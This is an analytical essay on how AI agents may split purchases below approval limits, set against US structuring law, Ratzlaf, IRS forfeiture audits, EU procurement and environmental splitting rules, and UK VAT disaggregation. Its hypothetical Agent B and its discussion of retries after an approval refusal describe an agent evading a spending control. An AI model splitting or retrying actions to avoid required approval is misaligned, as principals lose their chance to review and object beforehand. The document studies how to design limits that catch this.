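# Purposeful evasion and unintended splitting by AI agents under approval limits

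## Spending limits, approval thresholds and how agents break up tasks

An approval limit lets someone acting for another person or an organisation take actions up to a certain size, but requires them to ask before taking larger ones. A purchasing clerk, for example, may sign for small orders but must take large ones to a manager. Organisations now set the same kind of limit for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with outside tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment account. The principal is the person or organisation that the agent acts for and that sets its limits.

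Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform. Must the agent ask for the user's consent along the way, and if so, when and how often? An approval limit requires the agent to ask whenever a step reaches a set size. That works if large decisions are made in large steps, but agents often don't make them that way. An agent can complete a large task in many small steps without ever reaching the limit, sometimes to avoid asking for approval and sometimes for reasons unrelated to the limit.

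### What an approval limit is for

Pepperdine University's *Summary of Execution of Documents Policy* (2024), for example, sets such limits by transaction size. Designated approvers can authorise transactions of up to $25,000. Transactions above that and up to $50,000 require one authorised officer, and those from $50,001 to $3 million require two. Anything over 2% of the gross operating budget goes to the Board of Regents.

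The most obvious reason for a ladder like this is to limit losses. A clerk who misreads a price, or who steals, can do only limited damage before someone else has to agree. The extra signature also adds a second judgement, which is useful even when everyone is honest. For example, a manager who receives a request for ten monitors may know that the office is closing in March when the clerk does not. US federal agencies follow the "Green Book", *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress. It calls authorisation the principal means of assuring that staff enter only into valid transactions, and it suggests several levels of approval for riskier ones. It also tells managers to divide authorising, recording and reviewing among different people, to reduce the risk of error as well as misuse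 and fraud.

Asking for approval also leaves a record. GAO wants agencies to document transactions clearly enough that someone can examine them later. A request for approval is unusually useful for this because it shows the whole purchase, the reason for it and who agreed, while a list of orders shows only what the clerk bought.

GAO separates preventive controls, which stop an unwanted event before it happens, from detective controls, which find it afterwards, and tells managers to consider preventive controls first. An approval limit is a preventive control. If a purchase doesn't trigger it, the principal has to rely on detective controls, which work only after the money is spent.

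The effect of splitting a task depends on what the limit measures. A per-action limit applies to each action separately, and the agent must get approval for any action above it. A cumulative limit applies to the running total of related actions over a stated period or task. With a per-action limit of *L*, an agent that takes *n* actions can commit up to *n* × *L* without approval, so a hundred orders under a $500 limit can come to $50,000. With a cumulative limit of *C*, the agent can commit no more than *C* without approval, however many actions it takes.

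The General Services Administration's *Card/Account Holders and Approving Officials Purchase Training* says that US government purchase cards have both a single purchase limit and a monthly limit, and that the payment system declines any transaction that would exceed either. An approval limit only requires the buyer to ask first, but the counting is the same. Suppose a card has a single purchase limit of $500 and a monthly limit of $1,500, and its holder makes several purchases of $380 in one month. Each is below the single purchase limit, but the system would decline the fourth because it would bring the month's total to $1,520.

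Payment systems for agents have a similar pair. In AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, a user or agent signs off one specific amount for one finished checkout with a "closed" mandate. An "open" mandate sets constraints, such as a budget, within which the agent may buy on its own. In an example from Mastercard, a coffee shop's agent proposes a plan for building the shop's website, with an estimated budget, and the owner approves the plan by setting a spending limit for it.

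For small purchases, checking each order can be less precise than checking the total, because every order may be correctly approved while the total exceeds the limit. In ordinary auditing, by contrast, GAO generally treats a finer-grained control as more precise, since an analysis by budget category picks up errors that an analysis of the grand total would miss.

### How an agent turns a goal into steps

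A language model only produces text. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the loop that OpenAI's coding agent Codex uses to turn text into action, which he says is at the heart of every AI agent. A surrounding program, the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. If it requests a call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user, which Bolin notes could come after hundreds of calls.

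Suppose an agent with a $500 approval limit is asked to buy ten monitors at $190 each, $1,900 in all, for an organisation with five offices. It might first make one call to search for suppliers, another to fetch a price and another to look up the delivery addresses, and then a separate call for each order. A per-action limit applies to each call. Codex uses per-action approval for commands, with standing instructions that tell the model when to ask the user for permission to run one. The user therefore approves a command, which may be a very small part of the job.

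Agents usually do some planning before they call tools. In task decomposition, a planning agent breaks a goal into smaller steps, tool calls or subtasks. *GAP* (2025) formalizes this by having the agent divide a query into subtasks, each of which needs one or more tools, and arrange them in a graph. An arrow connects two subtasks when one needs the other's output, and subtasks with no arrow between them can run at the same time. In the monitor case, the price lookup has to come before the orders, but the order for the Leeds office doesn't depend on the order for the Cardiff office, so the plan contains five independent purchases. The graph doesn't show that the purchases share a budget, because its arrows only show which results feed into which subtasks. Five purchases that together break a limit therefore look the same in the graph as five that don't.

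### Why the steps are small

Engineers have good reasons to make agents work in small pieces, and approval limits don't figure in them.

One reason agents break up tasks is reliability. According to *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026), decomposition helps an agent produce more granular and reliable plans for each subtask. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), a catalogue of agent actions, lists decomposition as a planning action and cites the usual rationale that subproblems are often easier to solve than the original problem. Decomposition doesn't always help. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that one agent does better than several on questions that require a chain of linked facts when both get the same budget of thinking tokens (the units of text that a model processes). In one of the multi-agent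 systems it tested, the planner was instructed to break every question into small independent subtasks. An agent with such instructions will split a job whether or not splitting helps, so a pointless split is weak evidence of a hidden motive.

Limited memory is another reason agents break up tasks. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window, and long tasks overflow it. An engineer at Anthropic reported in March 2026 that models tend to lose coherence as the window fills, and described a system for building software that dealt with this partly by dividing the work into "sprints" of one feature each. From a one-sentence request for a video-game maker, the planning agent drew up sixteen features spread over ten sprints. When Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer removed the sprints, and the building agent then worked coherently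 for more than two hours without them. The size of the steps therefore depended on both the model and the harness around it. Similarly, a model upgrade might change how many orders a purchasing agent places, and so how often it has to ask for approval, even if the spending limit stays the same.

Short memory can also make an agent lose track of its total spending. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that decisions about what to keep can cause failures, because it is hard to know which tokens a later step will need. The price of an order from two hours ago could plausibly be lost, and the agent could then exceed a total limit without having the figures in front of it. Anthropic's own system keeps a full log of events outside the model's context window, but a person or program still has to add up the figures.

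Parallel work spreads the purchases across several agents. OpenAI offers a feature, available with its GPT-6.2 models, in which a root agent creates subagents, gives each a bounded task and combines their results. The company says this is faster because the tasks run at the same time, and that it helps each subagent focus by keeping unrelated material out of its context. By default, three subagents can be active at once, but there is no fixed cap on how many a run can create, and each can use the tools the developer has supplied. If one of those tools places orders, five subagents can each spend $380.

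The subagents would not necessarily know about each other's spending. *LCM* (2026) describes a design in which a subagent's intermediate tool calls stay private to it and the parent agent receives only the final answer. This isolation is meant to save the parent's context for coordinating the work. But if the final answer is "monitors ordered for Leeds", the parent has no price to add to a total. In OpenAI's version, the developer's own application executes the calls to its tools, whichever agent made them, so it could also keep a ledger of what the agents spend through those tools.

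Some splitting is a mistake. In June 2025, the software developer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic as saying that early versions of its research system would create 50 subagents for a simple query. Anthropic's engineers reduced such errors mainly by rewriting the prompts.

Tools also limit the size of each step. The command tool in Codex takes a timeout, and a job that would outlast it has to run in shorter pieces. A supplier's ordering tool might accept no more than two units per call, so any agent buying ten monitors through it would have to place five orders.

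Retries deserve more suspicion. In Anthropic's managed system, the harness returns a failed call to the model as an error, and the model may try again. If an order for ten monitors fails because the warehouse has only four, placing a smaller order is competent work. If the order fails because it needs approval, the refusal can reach the model as the same kind of error, and a smaller order is again a way to get the job done. Whether the second case counts as evasion depends on what one means by an agent's purpose, which is a matter of degree.

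Finally, agents' habit of breaking up tasks comes partly from people. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* says its designers looked to human engineers for inspiration, and "sprint" is a term from human software teams. Developers now also train the habit into models. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.6 end-to-end with methods that include parallel decomposition. In human purchasing, GSA's training for government cardholders similarly recommends small-scale purchases to avoid wasteful stockpiling. An agent that followed this advice would buy frugally and also reach its approval limit less often.

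### Two agents, one set of orders

Two agents are given the monitor task. Agent A places five orders of two monitors, at $380 each, because the monitors are going to five offices. Agent B places the same five orders because a single order for ten would have required approval. The order records are identical, with the same supplier, amounts, addresses and dates.

Both agents split their tasks, which means they used several actions, each below the per-action limit, where one could have been enough. (The related term accumulation covers separate small actions, such as a month of unconnected purchases, whose total would have needed approval as a single action.) Agent A's was emergent splitting, because it resulted from how the agent planned the task and not from any intention to avoid the limit. Agent B's was purposeful evasion, because the agent chose to split the task at least partly to avoid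 the limit.

The pattern of the orders doesn't show whether the split was purposeful evasion or unintended. Three monitors cost $570, so each order under the $500 limit can include at most two, and buying all ten takes at least five orders. An auditor checking for evasion would look for exactly this minimum, but there are also five offices, so placing one order per office would produce the same number.

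A per-action limit of $500 allows both agents' orders. A cumulative limit of $500 for the task stops both agents at the second order, which would bring the total to $760. To stop only B, the principal would need a motive test, which applies only if the actor aimed to avoid the limit. Evidence of that aim would have to come from something other than the orders. An effects test instead applies whenever the combined result crosses the limit, regardless of the actor's aim.

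Rules for people address both purposeful evasion and unintended splitting, sometimes together. GSA's training describes Joe, a cardholder who needs a hundred widgets, finds that they cost more than his limit and asks the shop to ring them up as two transactions. GSA forbids this because cardholders may never *intentionally* divide a purchase to get under a limit. It also says that all the parts of a defined need count as one purchase, which would seem to cover a cardholder who divided the order without considering the limit. Banking law has a separate offence, structuring, for breaking up transactions to evade a reporting requirement.

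This raises two questions about agents. Does the difference between A and B matter if the principal ends up with the same monitors, the same bill and no chance to object beforehand? If it does, should the approval limit depend on that difference, or should it apply to the $1,900 regardless, with the agent's reasons left for a separate inquiry?

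## Why the law against structuring asks about purpose

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. Congress passed the law because criminals were increasingly using banks to move money. A customer with $18,000 in cash can avoid the report by depositing $9,000 today and $9,000 tomorrow, much as a purchasing agent can avoid an approval request by splitting a purchase. Splitting the deposit is a federal crime, called structuring, if the customer does it to avoid the report, but it is legal if the customer has some other reason.

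### What the government has to prove

Section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, creates the offence. It applies to anyone who, "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirement, causes a bank to file no report or a false or incomplete one, or structures a transaction. Attempting to structure a transaction or helping someone else do it is also an offence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person also breaks another federal law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

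The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which investigates structuring. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) lists three things the government must prove: that the person engaged in acts of structuring, knew that banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and intended to evade that report. The third implies the second, since a person has to know about the report to intend to evade it.

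FinCEN (2025), the Treasury bureau that administers the reporting rules, gives the regulatory definition of structuring as conducting cash transactions in any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, in any manner, for the purpose of evading the report. Without the condition about purpose, the definition would cover almost any use of cash at a bank, including an ordinary deposit.

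Because the law against structuring depends on purpose, it also covers transactions that banks don't add together. A bank must add up the cash transactions a customer makes in one business day, whatever the reason for them, but not those made on different days. Deposits of $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Tuesday therefore produce no report. They are still structuring if the customer spread them over two days to avoid a report.

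When Congress created the offence in 1986, a Senate committee illustrated it with someone who uses $18,000 in cash to buy two $9,000 cashier's checks, at two banks or on two days. (A cashier's check is drawn on the bank's own funds.) The person is liable only if the aim was to prevent a report. Splitting $2,000 into four $500 transactions would not be an offence, because a single $2,000 transaction would not have needed a report. Two people who buy the same $9,000 checks for different reasons are in the same position as the two purchasing agents that placed identical orders, and a motive test distinguishes them.

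Congress acted because courts disagreed about whether existing law covered splitting. The duty to report falls on the bank. The Treasury could have extended it to customers but chose not to, so prosecutors relied on general laws against concealing facts from federal agencies. One appeals court accepted this approach against a defendant charged with buying about 21 cashier's checks, each for less than $10,000, to conceal about $185,200 in cash. Other courts held that customers had no duty to avoid splitting their transactions.

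### *Ratzlaf v. United States*

The 1986 law left open how much a person had to know to be guilty, and the U.S. Supreme Court answered that question in *Ratzlaf et ux. v. United States* (1994). In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a debt of $160,000 playing blackjack at a casino in Reno, Nevada. A week later he returned with $100,000 in cash. An official told him that the casino had to report cash transactions above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check without a report. The casino then lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. The banks also had to report large cash transactions, so Ratzlaf bought checks for less than $10,000, each from a different bank.

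At some banks, Ratzlaf and his wife each tried to buy a check, then cancelled when staff said the bank would have to file a report. The cancellations are better evidence of purpose than the size of the checks, because plenty of people might want a check for $9,500 for reasons unrelated to reporting.

Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the transactions to avoid the reports, but argued that he hadn't known this was illegal. The trial judge told the jury that the government didn't have to prove he knew. The jury convicted him, and the appeal court upheld the conviction.

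The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. A separate section set the penalties, and it applied only to a person "willfully violating" the rules. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, held that "willfully" had to require something beyond the purpose that section 5324 already required. In cases about other reporting duties in that part of the law, appeal courts had read the word to require a purpose to disobey the law. The government therefore had to prove that Ratzlaf knew structuring was unlawful.

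The government had argued that ordinary people don't structure transactions innocently. Ginsburg responded with examples of people who might. A small-business owner who knows that the IRS can see the bank's reports might deposit $9,500 twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, to reduce the risk of an audit. Someone else might make small deposits for fear that the reports will attract burglars, or to hide wealth from a former spouse. Ginsburg also pointed to legal splitting in tax law. In an 1873 case, the Court had said that a person could avoid a two-cent tax on checks of $20 or more by paying with two $10 checks. And many taxpayers gave $10,000 on 31 December and another $10,000 the next day to stay under a yearly limit on gifts.

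None of these is an example of emergent splitting. Unlike the agent with five offices to supply, the business owner and the person who fears burglars split their deposits to avoid the report, and they are sympathetic because of their reasons for avoiding it. The justices disagreed about whether purposeful evasion is always blameworthy enough to punish, but both sides accepted that splitting without that purpose was no crime under section 5324.

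Justice Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, argued that ignorance of the law is normally no excuse and that a purpose to evade the report was enough to make the act willful. He reasoned that anyone guilty of structuring knows that the government regulates large cash transactions, and so has had some warning. He also doubted that the business owner would be guilty at all if she had legitimate business reasons for frequent deposits. He rejected the comparison with taxes because avoiding tax is an accepted part of the tax system, while avoiding a cash report deprives the government of the information that the law exists to collect.

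Blackmun's point about information is sound, but it applies equally to people who split transactions by accident. If a shop deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Tuesday because that is what it took in each day, the government gets no report either. The lost information can't be the whole reason for punishing structuring, so defenders of a purpose requirement need a further reason to treat deliberate and accidental splitting differently.

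The justices also disagreed about proof. Blackmun thought that having to prove that defendants knew structuring was illegal would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible. Ginsburg replied that juries could infer this knowledge from a defendant's conduct, and that even on Blackmun's reading they would have to decide whether the defendant knew about the bank's duty to report.

### What Congress changed in 1994

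Blackmun was at least partly right about the immediate effect. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, part of a manual for prosecutors, records that investigators in completed cases had generally not collected evidence that defendants knew structuring was illegal. Prosecutors had to drop many pending cases, and people already convicted began to petition the courts.

Congress changed the law within the year. In a House debate in March, Representative Neal of North Carolina explained that the amendment would require prosecutors to prove only that a defendant structured transactions with intent to evade the reporting requirements (Congressional Record, *General Leave*, 1994). The amendment took effect on 23 September 1994. It gave section 5324 its own penalty clause, without the word "willfully", and kept the phrase "for the purpose of evading".

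Ginsburg's business owner would therefore be guilty today even if she had never heard of structuring, but a shopkeeper who made the same deposits only because her takings came to $9,500 would not be. The Court's stricter reading of "willful" may still matter elsewhere. Williams argues in *The Willful Standard in Bank Criminal Statutes* that it could apply to many other financial and regulatory offences that use the word.

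### Reasons for a purpose requirement

Congress could have dropped the purpose requirement along with the willfulness one, and made it an offence to split a sum above $10,000. One reason not to is that a person who faces five years in prison should have done something wrong, and making a series of medium-sized deposits isn't wrong in itself. Government lawyers made this argument to the Senate in 1986, when they wrote that proof of purpose "shields innocent conduct from prosecution."

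The law also asks about purpose because many people have ordinary reasons for handling cash in amounts below $10,000. Business owners have told IRS agents that their insurance policies restricted how much cash they could handle, or that they were withdrawing money to buy stock. A rule that banned the pattern regardless of purpose would make them offenders. They would also have little warning, since a customer who has never heard of the $10,000 report has no reason to think the size of a deposit matters.

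Both reasons are about punishment, and they are much weaker when the only consequence is a report. For example, if a customer deposits $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 in the afternoon, the bank files a report based on the daily total. It doesn't ask why there were two deposits, and nobody accuses the customer of anything. An approval limit for an AI agent is more like the daily total than like the crime of structuring, because an agent that reaches the limit only has to ask for approval. So the case for requiring purpose in criminal law doesn't carry over to approval limits without further argument, even if a machine can have a purpose in the relevant sense.

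### The record of forfeiture

A purpose requirement protects people only if someone checks their purpose. To convict someone of structuring, prosecutors have to prove purpose beyond reasonable doubt, but the government can also take the money through civil forfeiture without convicting or even charging anyone. To seize an account, IRS agents normally had to persuade a judge that there was probable cause to believe the owner had structured transactions. To keep the money, the government had to show that the owner had more likely than not done so.

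TIGTA randomly sampled 306 of 431 investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which the IRS had seized assets through the civil process, mainly for structuring. It dropped five that didn't fit its criteria and could establish where the money came from in 278 of the remaining 301. In 252 of those 278, or 91%, the money came from a legal source and TIGTA found no sign that it was involved in other illegal activity. The IRS had identified tax violations in 21 of the 252. In the other 231, TIGTA found no evidence of any offence except the alleged structuring, and the owners forfeited $17.1 million.

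The investigators had mostly relied on the pattern of transactions. TIGTA examined warrant applications or similar documents for 235 investigations. Of these, 209 listed cash transactions between $9,000 and $10,000, and 203 listed transactions on consecutive days. In 68 cases, the same documents showed that the owner had also made transactions above $10,000, which is evidence against an intent to avoid reports. Some documents had better evidence of purpose, such as a teller's recollection that a customer took back part of the cash on learning that the bank would have to report it. But only six included any interview with the owner from before the seizure.

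Agents usually interviewed the owners after taking the money. TIGTA obtained records of 229 interviews. In 141 of them (about 62%), the owner both knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted to keeping transactions under $10,000 on purpose. That share may overstate how many were guilty, since a shopkeeper who stayed under $10,000 for insurance reasons could truthfully say both things. Agents told owners of their right to remain silent in only five of the 229 interviews. In 54 cases the owner gave an explanation TIGTA considered reasonable, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that the IRS had considered the explanation.

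Of the 252 owners whose money came from legal sources, only one took the case as far as a judge's decision, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline. In at least 37 investigations, the government appeared to have offered not to prosecute as part of a settlement. So although the law required purpose, in practice the IRS could take money based on a pattern that innocent people also produce.

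The Institute for Justice's *Beyond Taxes* describes two cases involving the law firm's clients. Carole Hinders ran a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa and often deposited small sums. The Hirsch brothers supplied convenience stores on Long Island, whose owners often paid in cash, and the IRS seized more than $446,000 from the brothers. Neither Hinders nor the Hirsches faced criminal charges, and all of them eventually got their money back.

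The TIGTA figures also bear on whether a purpose to evade is a sign of further harm. In 39 interviews, owners said they wanted to keep their transactions from the government, for reasons that included wanting to "avoid an audit". Yet investigators rarely established that such evasion concealed another crime. If most people who evade a report have nothing worse to hide, their evasion is weak evidence of further harm.

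That inference has limits. The sample covers civil seizures, so it can't show what share of all structuring involves legal money, and cases with obvious drug money may well have gone through the criminal courts. The evidence on tax is even weaker. TIGTA found signs of a civil tax examination in only five of the 301 cases, and it thought the pattern of transactions in many of the cases might indicate tax avoidance. The IRS objected that the law doesn't require an illegal source and that the auditors were wrong to divide the cases that way. The IRS was right about the law, but TIGTA's complaint was that the IRS had set up the forfeiture programme to disrupt criminal enterprises and had mostly used it against lawful businesses.

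The IRS had already announced in October 2014 that it would stop seizing legally earned money for structuring except in exceptional circumstances, and the Justice Department adopted similar restrictions in 2015. Congress wrote the change into law in 2019. Reason's *New Law Stops IRS From Stealing People's Money* reports that the IRS may now seize property for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal some other crime. The IRS must also notify the owner within 30 days, and the owner gets a hearing on whether there was probable cause. According to the Institute for Justice, structuring fell from more than 25% of IRS seizures in 2012 to 0.5% in 2019, and the IRS returned over $9.9 million to 174 owners.

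The 2019 law did not change section 5324. A person who splits legally earned cash to avoid a report still commits a crime, but that purpose is no longer enough for the IRS to seize the money.

### When a bank should suspect a purpose

Banks have to judge purpose too. Apart from the automatic report above $10,000, they must file a suspicious activity report on transactions of at least $5,000 if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer designed them to evade the automatic report. A bank sees the amounts and dates but usually not the customer's reasons.

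In October 2025 FinCEN and four other regulators said that a transaction or series of transactions near the $10,000 threshold doesn't require a suspicious activity report unless the bank has reason to suspect evasion. Banks must still run programmes designed to detect structuring, and they may use automated monitoring. An alert about several $9,500 deposits can therefore be a reason to look at an account, but the bank doesn't have to report the customer because of the amounts alone.

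The regulators said their answers didn't change any existing requirement. They wanted to free banks for more useful work. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance* notes that John Hurley, a Treasury under secretary, had called it inefficient and unnecessary to spend time and money reporting structuring data about legitimate businesses.

Automatic reports, which don't depend on anyone's purpose, have a similar drawback. In the 1994 debate, Neal said that banks were filing 10 million of them a year and that the bill was meant to eliminate 30% of them, because reports on legitimate transactions made the useful ones harder to find. Under an effects test, a bank doesn't have to guess at motives, but the test can produce more reports than investigators can use.

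The $10,000 threshold may now rise. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reported in July that FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, had said senior Treasury officials might take steps to raise it, although a related rule proposal didn't include the change. *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in September that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering higher thresholds for both kinds of report, and might also consider how long a bank had known its customer. A long relationship would at least give the bank a record of the customer's normal takings to compare with a run of $9,500 deposits. A higher threshold would probably leave fewer small businesses near it, but banks would still have to work out why a customer had split a deposit into amounts just below it.

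## Legal rules that add up transactions whatever the purpose

In the US regulations, the ban on structuring directly follows a rule that requires banks to add up a customer's cash transactions over a business day. The ban is a motive test, and the adding-up rule is an effects test. Procurement, tax, environmental and securities law also have effects tests, sometimes alongside a motive test. These effects tests differ in whose actions they combine, over what period, and which reasons for splitting they allow.

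### One customer's cash in one day

The cash rule, in title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*), requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. Cash in and cash out count separately, so a customer who deposits $6,000 and withdraws $5,000 on the same day doesn't reach the threshold.

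The bank must add up transactions across all its domestic branches and count deposits made at night, over a weekend or on a holiday as received on the next business day. A shop that leaves $4,000 in the night safe on each of Friday, Saturday and Sunday is therefore treated as having deposited $12,000 on Monday, and the bank must report it.

A bank must add up split cash transactions whatever the reason for the split, but only if it knows they are by or on behalf of the same person. The transactions can be in different accounts. In an example from FinCEN, a bank knows that a man has deposited cash in his own account and, later the same day, in his employer's, so it has to add the two deposits together. The rule is harder to apply to linked companies. FinCEN considered a Mr. Smith who was the main owner of three businesses and paid the employees of all three from one account. It ruled that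 whether transactions are by or on behalf of the same person depends on all the facts and circumstances, so even this mechanical rule requires someone to decide who counts as one customer.

Unlike the adding-up rule, which applies to the bank, the ban on structuring in section 1010.314 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) applies to the customer and has no one-day limit.

A related rule, on carrying money across the US border, combines an effects test and a motive test in one definition. According to the eCFR, a traveller moves more than $10,000 "at one time" if the total passes that amount on one calendar day, or on one or more days if the purpose is to evade the report. Someone who takes $6,000 abroad on Monday and another $6,000 on Tuesday has moved $12,000 at one time only if the aim was to avoid reporting it. The effects test needs a time limit because almost anyone's total will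 pass $10,000 eventually, and the motive test covers people who deliberately wait until the period ends.

### Public contracts and objective reasons

The European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) sets out how public authorities must award contracts above certain values. Under Article 5(3), an authority may not choose a method of estimating a contract's value "with the intention of excluding it from the scope of this Directive". It also may not subdivide a purchase "with the effect of preventing it from falling within the scope", unless objective reasons justify the division.

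The directive therefore applies a motive test to the estimate and an effects test to the division. A plausible reason is that an authority can often estimate a contract's value in several reasonable ways, such as from last year's spending or next year's forecast, so a low figure proves little without evidence of why the authority chose that method. The motive test is also the older of the two tests. Nordic Procurement Enforcement, a legal research project, traces similar wording about intention to the 1993 directive on buying goods.

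Suppose the procedures start at €200,000 and a city needs school furniture worth €300,000. If an official places three orders of €100,000, the city has broken the second sentence even if the official has never heard of the threshold. The city's only defence is an objective reason for dividing the order, which other people can check without knowing what the official was thinking. An official with a sound objective reason would seem to satisfy the second sentence even if they privately wanted to avoid a competition.

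Under the directive's preamble, one objective reason is that a school or other unit is independently responsible for its own buying, but decentralised purchasing alone is not enough. Under Article 5(2), an authority made up of separate operational units must normally count the total for all of them, but a unit that is independently responsible for its purchases may count its own alone. If the organisation that needed ten monitors for five offices were a public authority, the five orders would count together despite their separate delivery addresses, because one agent bought for all the offices.

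The directive totals the value of recurring contracts over twelve months or a financial year, so an authority can't avoid the procedures by renewing a small contract every month.

These rules may soon move to a new law. According to the law firm Jones Day, the European Commission proposed on September 9, 2026 to replace the EU's three core procurement directives with a single regulation. The Commission estimates in *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules* that the reform would save €650 million a year in administrative costs, €570 million of it for companies. Procedures this expensive are a reason for authorities to want small contracts, and also a reason not to combine largely unrelated purchases.

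### Why Britain dropped a motive test

A business in the UK must register for value added tax (VAT), and start charging it to customers, when its taxable sales pass a threshold. The current *Value Added Tax Act 1994, Schedule 1* (1994) sets that threshold at £90,000 over the previous year, checked at the end of each month. A business must also register if it has reasonable grounds to expect sales above £90,000 in the next 30 days.

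An owner can stay below the VAT threshold by dividing a business among several people or companies. *Separating Businesses* (Warren, 2002) describes a well-known case from the early 1990s in which the owner of twelve launderettes in twelve towns ran each one through a separate company. Each shop was below the threshold, so none of the companies had to charge VAT.

The UK tax authority, HMRC, could already direct that several people count as a single business. But under the original *Value Added Tax Act 1994* (1994), it first had to be satisfied that avoiding registration was at least one of the main reasons for the arrangement. Parliament repealed that condition in 1997. HMRC's *Statement of Practice 4 (1983)*, since updated to cover the change, explains that intention had been difficult to establish. It says that businesses gave apparently legitimate reasons for separating, which HMRC believed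 were secondary to avoiding registration, and that avoidance remained widespread. HMRC gives no figures for this and was not a neutral observer. Still, the difficulty is easy to see, because the launderette owner could truthfully have said that separate companies stopped one failing shop from ruining the other eleven, whether or not that was the real reason for having them.

The 1997 change let the tax authority treat separate businesses as one without showing a motive. HMRC's staff manual, *VAT Single Entity and Disaggregation*, says staff don't have to prove an intention to avoid VAT, but they must prove that an artificial separation resulted in VAT being avoided.

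HMRC can combine businesses only if their separation is artificial. In deciding this, it must consider how closely the businesses are bound by financial, economic and organisational links. HMRC's examples include one business supporting another financially, both serving the same customers, and both using the same managers, staff, premises or equipment. For example, a couple might run a pub as two businesses, with one partner selling £70,000 of drinks a year and the other selling £40,000 of meals. Neither business reaches the £90,000 threshold, but together they take £110,000. If they share a kitchen, a till and customers, HMRC can treat them as one business whatever reason the couple give for the arrangement. A genuinely franchised food counter inside the pub would normally remain separate.

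HMRC still considers purpose to some extent. It describes its target as separations that are "a contrived device set up to circumvent the normal VAT registration rules", and calling something a contrived device is hard without some view of why its owner contrived it. But an inspector can't see why a couple divided their business, and the legal test now depends on the kind of evidence the inspector can collect, such as a shared till.

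The consequences are also fairly mild. A direction takes effect on the day HMRC makes it or later, so the couple wouldn't owe VAT under it on their earlier sales. From then on, each of them would be liable for all the VAT due from the combined business. The 1997 change brought no new penalties, although HMRC warned it would reconsider if artificial separation continued. A business can appeal to a tribunal, which decides whether HMRC could reasonably have been satisfied that there were grounds for combining the businesses.

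### Separate developers on the same land

The VAT rule combines people who have close links, while environmental law sometimes requires governments to consider the combined effect of people who have no links.

An EU directive of 1985 required member states to assess projects likely to have significant effects on the environment before approving them. The Court of Justice of the European Union notes that a 2011 directive has since replaced it and keeps the same basic requirement. For some types of project, states could set thresholds to decide which needed an assessment. Ireland set them at 70 hectares for planting new forest, 100 hectares for reclaiming land and 50 hectares for extracting peat.

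The forestry threshold already had an aggregation rule, which counted adjacent land that the same applicant had planted, or had paid someone else to plant, within the previous three years. The European Commission still took Ireland to the European Court of Justice, partly because many small projects could together do serious damage without any of them needing an assessment. The court decided the case, *Commission v Ireland*, in *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (1999).

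The Commission's examples included the Burren, an area of limestone pavement in County Clare with rare plants and many archaeological remains. A survey there had found 59 new reclamation sites covering 256 hectares, an average of just over four hectares each, far below the threshold of 100. Ireland replied that about 250 hectares was insignificant in an area of about 30,000. On Clonfinane Bog in County Tipperary, peat extraction began in 1994 on less than 50 hectares. It covered more than 50 by the time someone asked in 1996 whether it needed an assessment. Ireland didn't dispute that no peat project had ever had one.

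Ireland mainly argued that the Commission hadn't shown that anyone had abused the thresholds. The Court held that the Commission didn't need to show this, because the defect was in the wording of the Irish law. EU environmental policy was to prevent damage at its source, so the Commission could act before the damage occurred. The Court found that Ireland had exceeded its discretion by setting thresholds for forestry, reclamation and peat without ensuring that "the splitting of projects" couldn't circumvent the directive's objective.

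The Court applied the word "circumvent" to more than deliberate evasion. In its forestry example, developers who might never have met plant near each other, and each stays within 70 hectares over three years. Ireland added up each developer's planting separately, so its three-year total couldn't show how much they had planted together. A cumulative limit on each of several AI agents would have the same gap if nobody added up the agents' actions together.

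Under the Court's ruling, a state could exempt a whole type of project only if the exempt projects, viewed together, were unlikely to have significant effects. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to consider the total in advance, even if no developer has done anything wrong. The Court didn't prescribe a period or distance within which states had to combine projects.

Ireland also objected that assessing a very small area of bog could cost more than the peat was worth, and that requiring an assessment every time would end farmers' traditional right to cut turf for their own use. The Court answered that thresholds could vary with a project's nature and location. It also pointed out that a single small project can cause serious damage in a sensitive place, which a total of hectares would not show. It rejected the Commission's complaint about sheep farming because the Commission hadn't shown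 that grazing sheep was a "project". Before applying a rule that adds items up, someone has to decide what counts as an item and whether size is the right thing to measure.

### What the buyer knew

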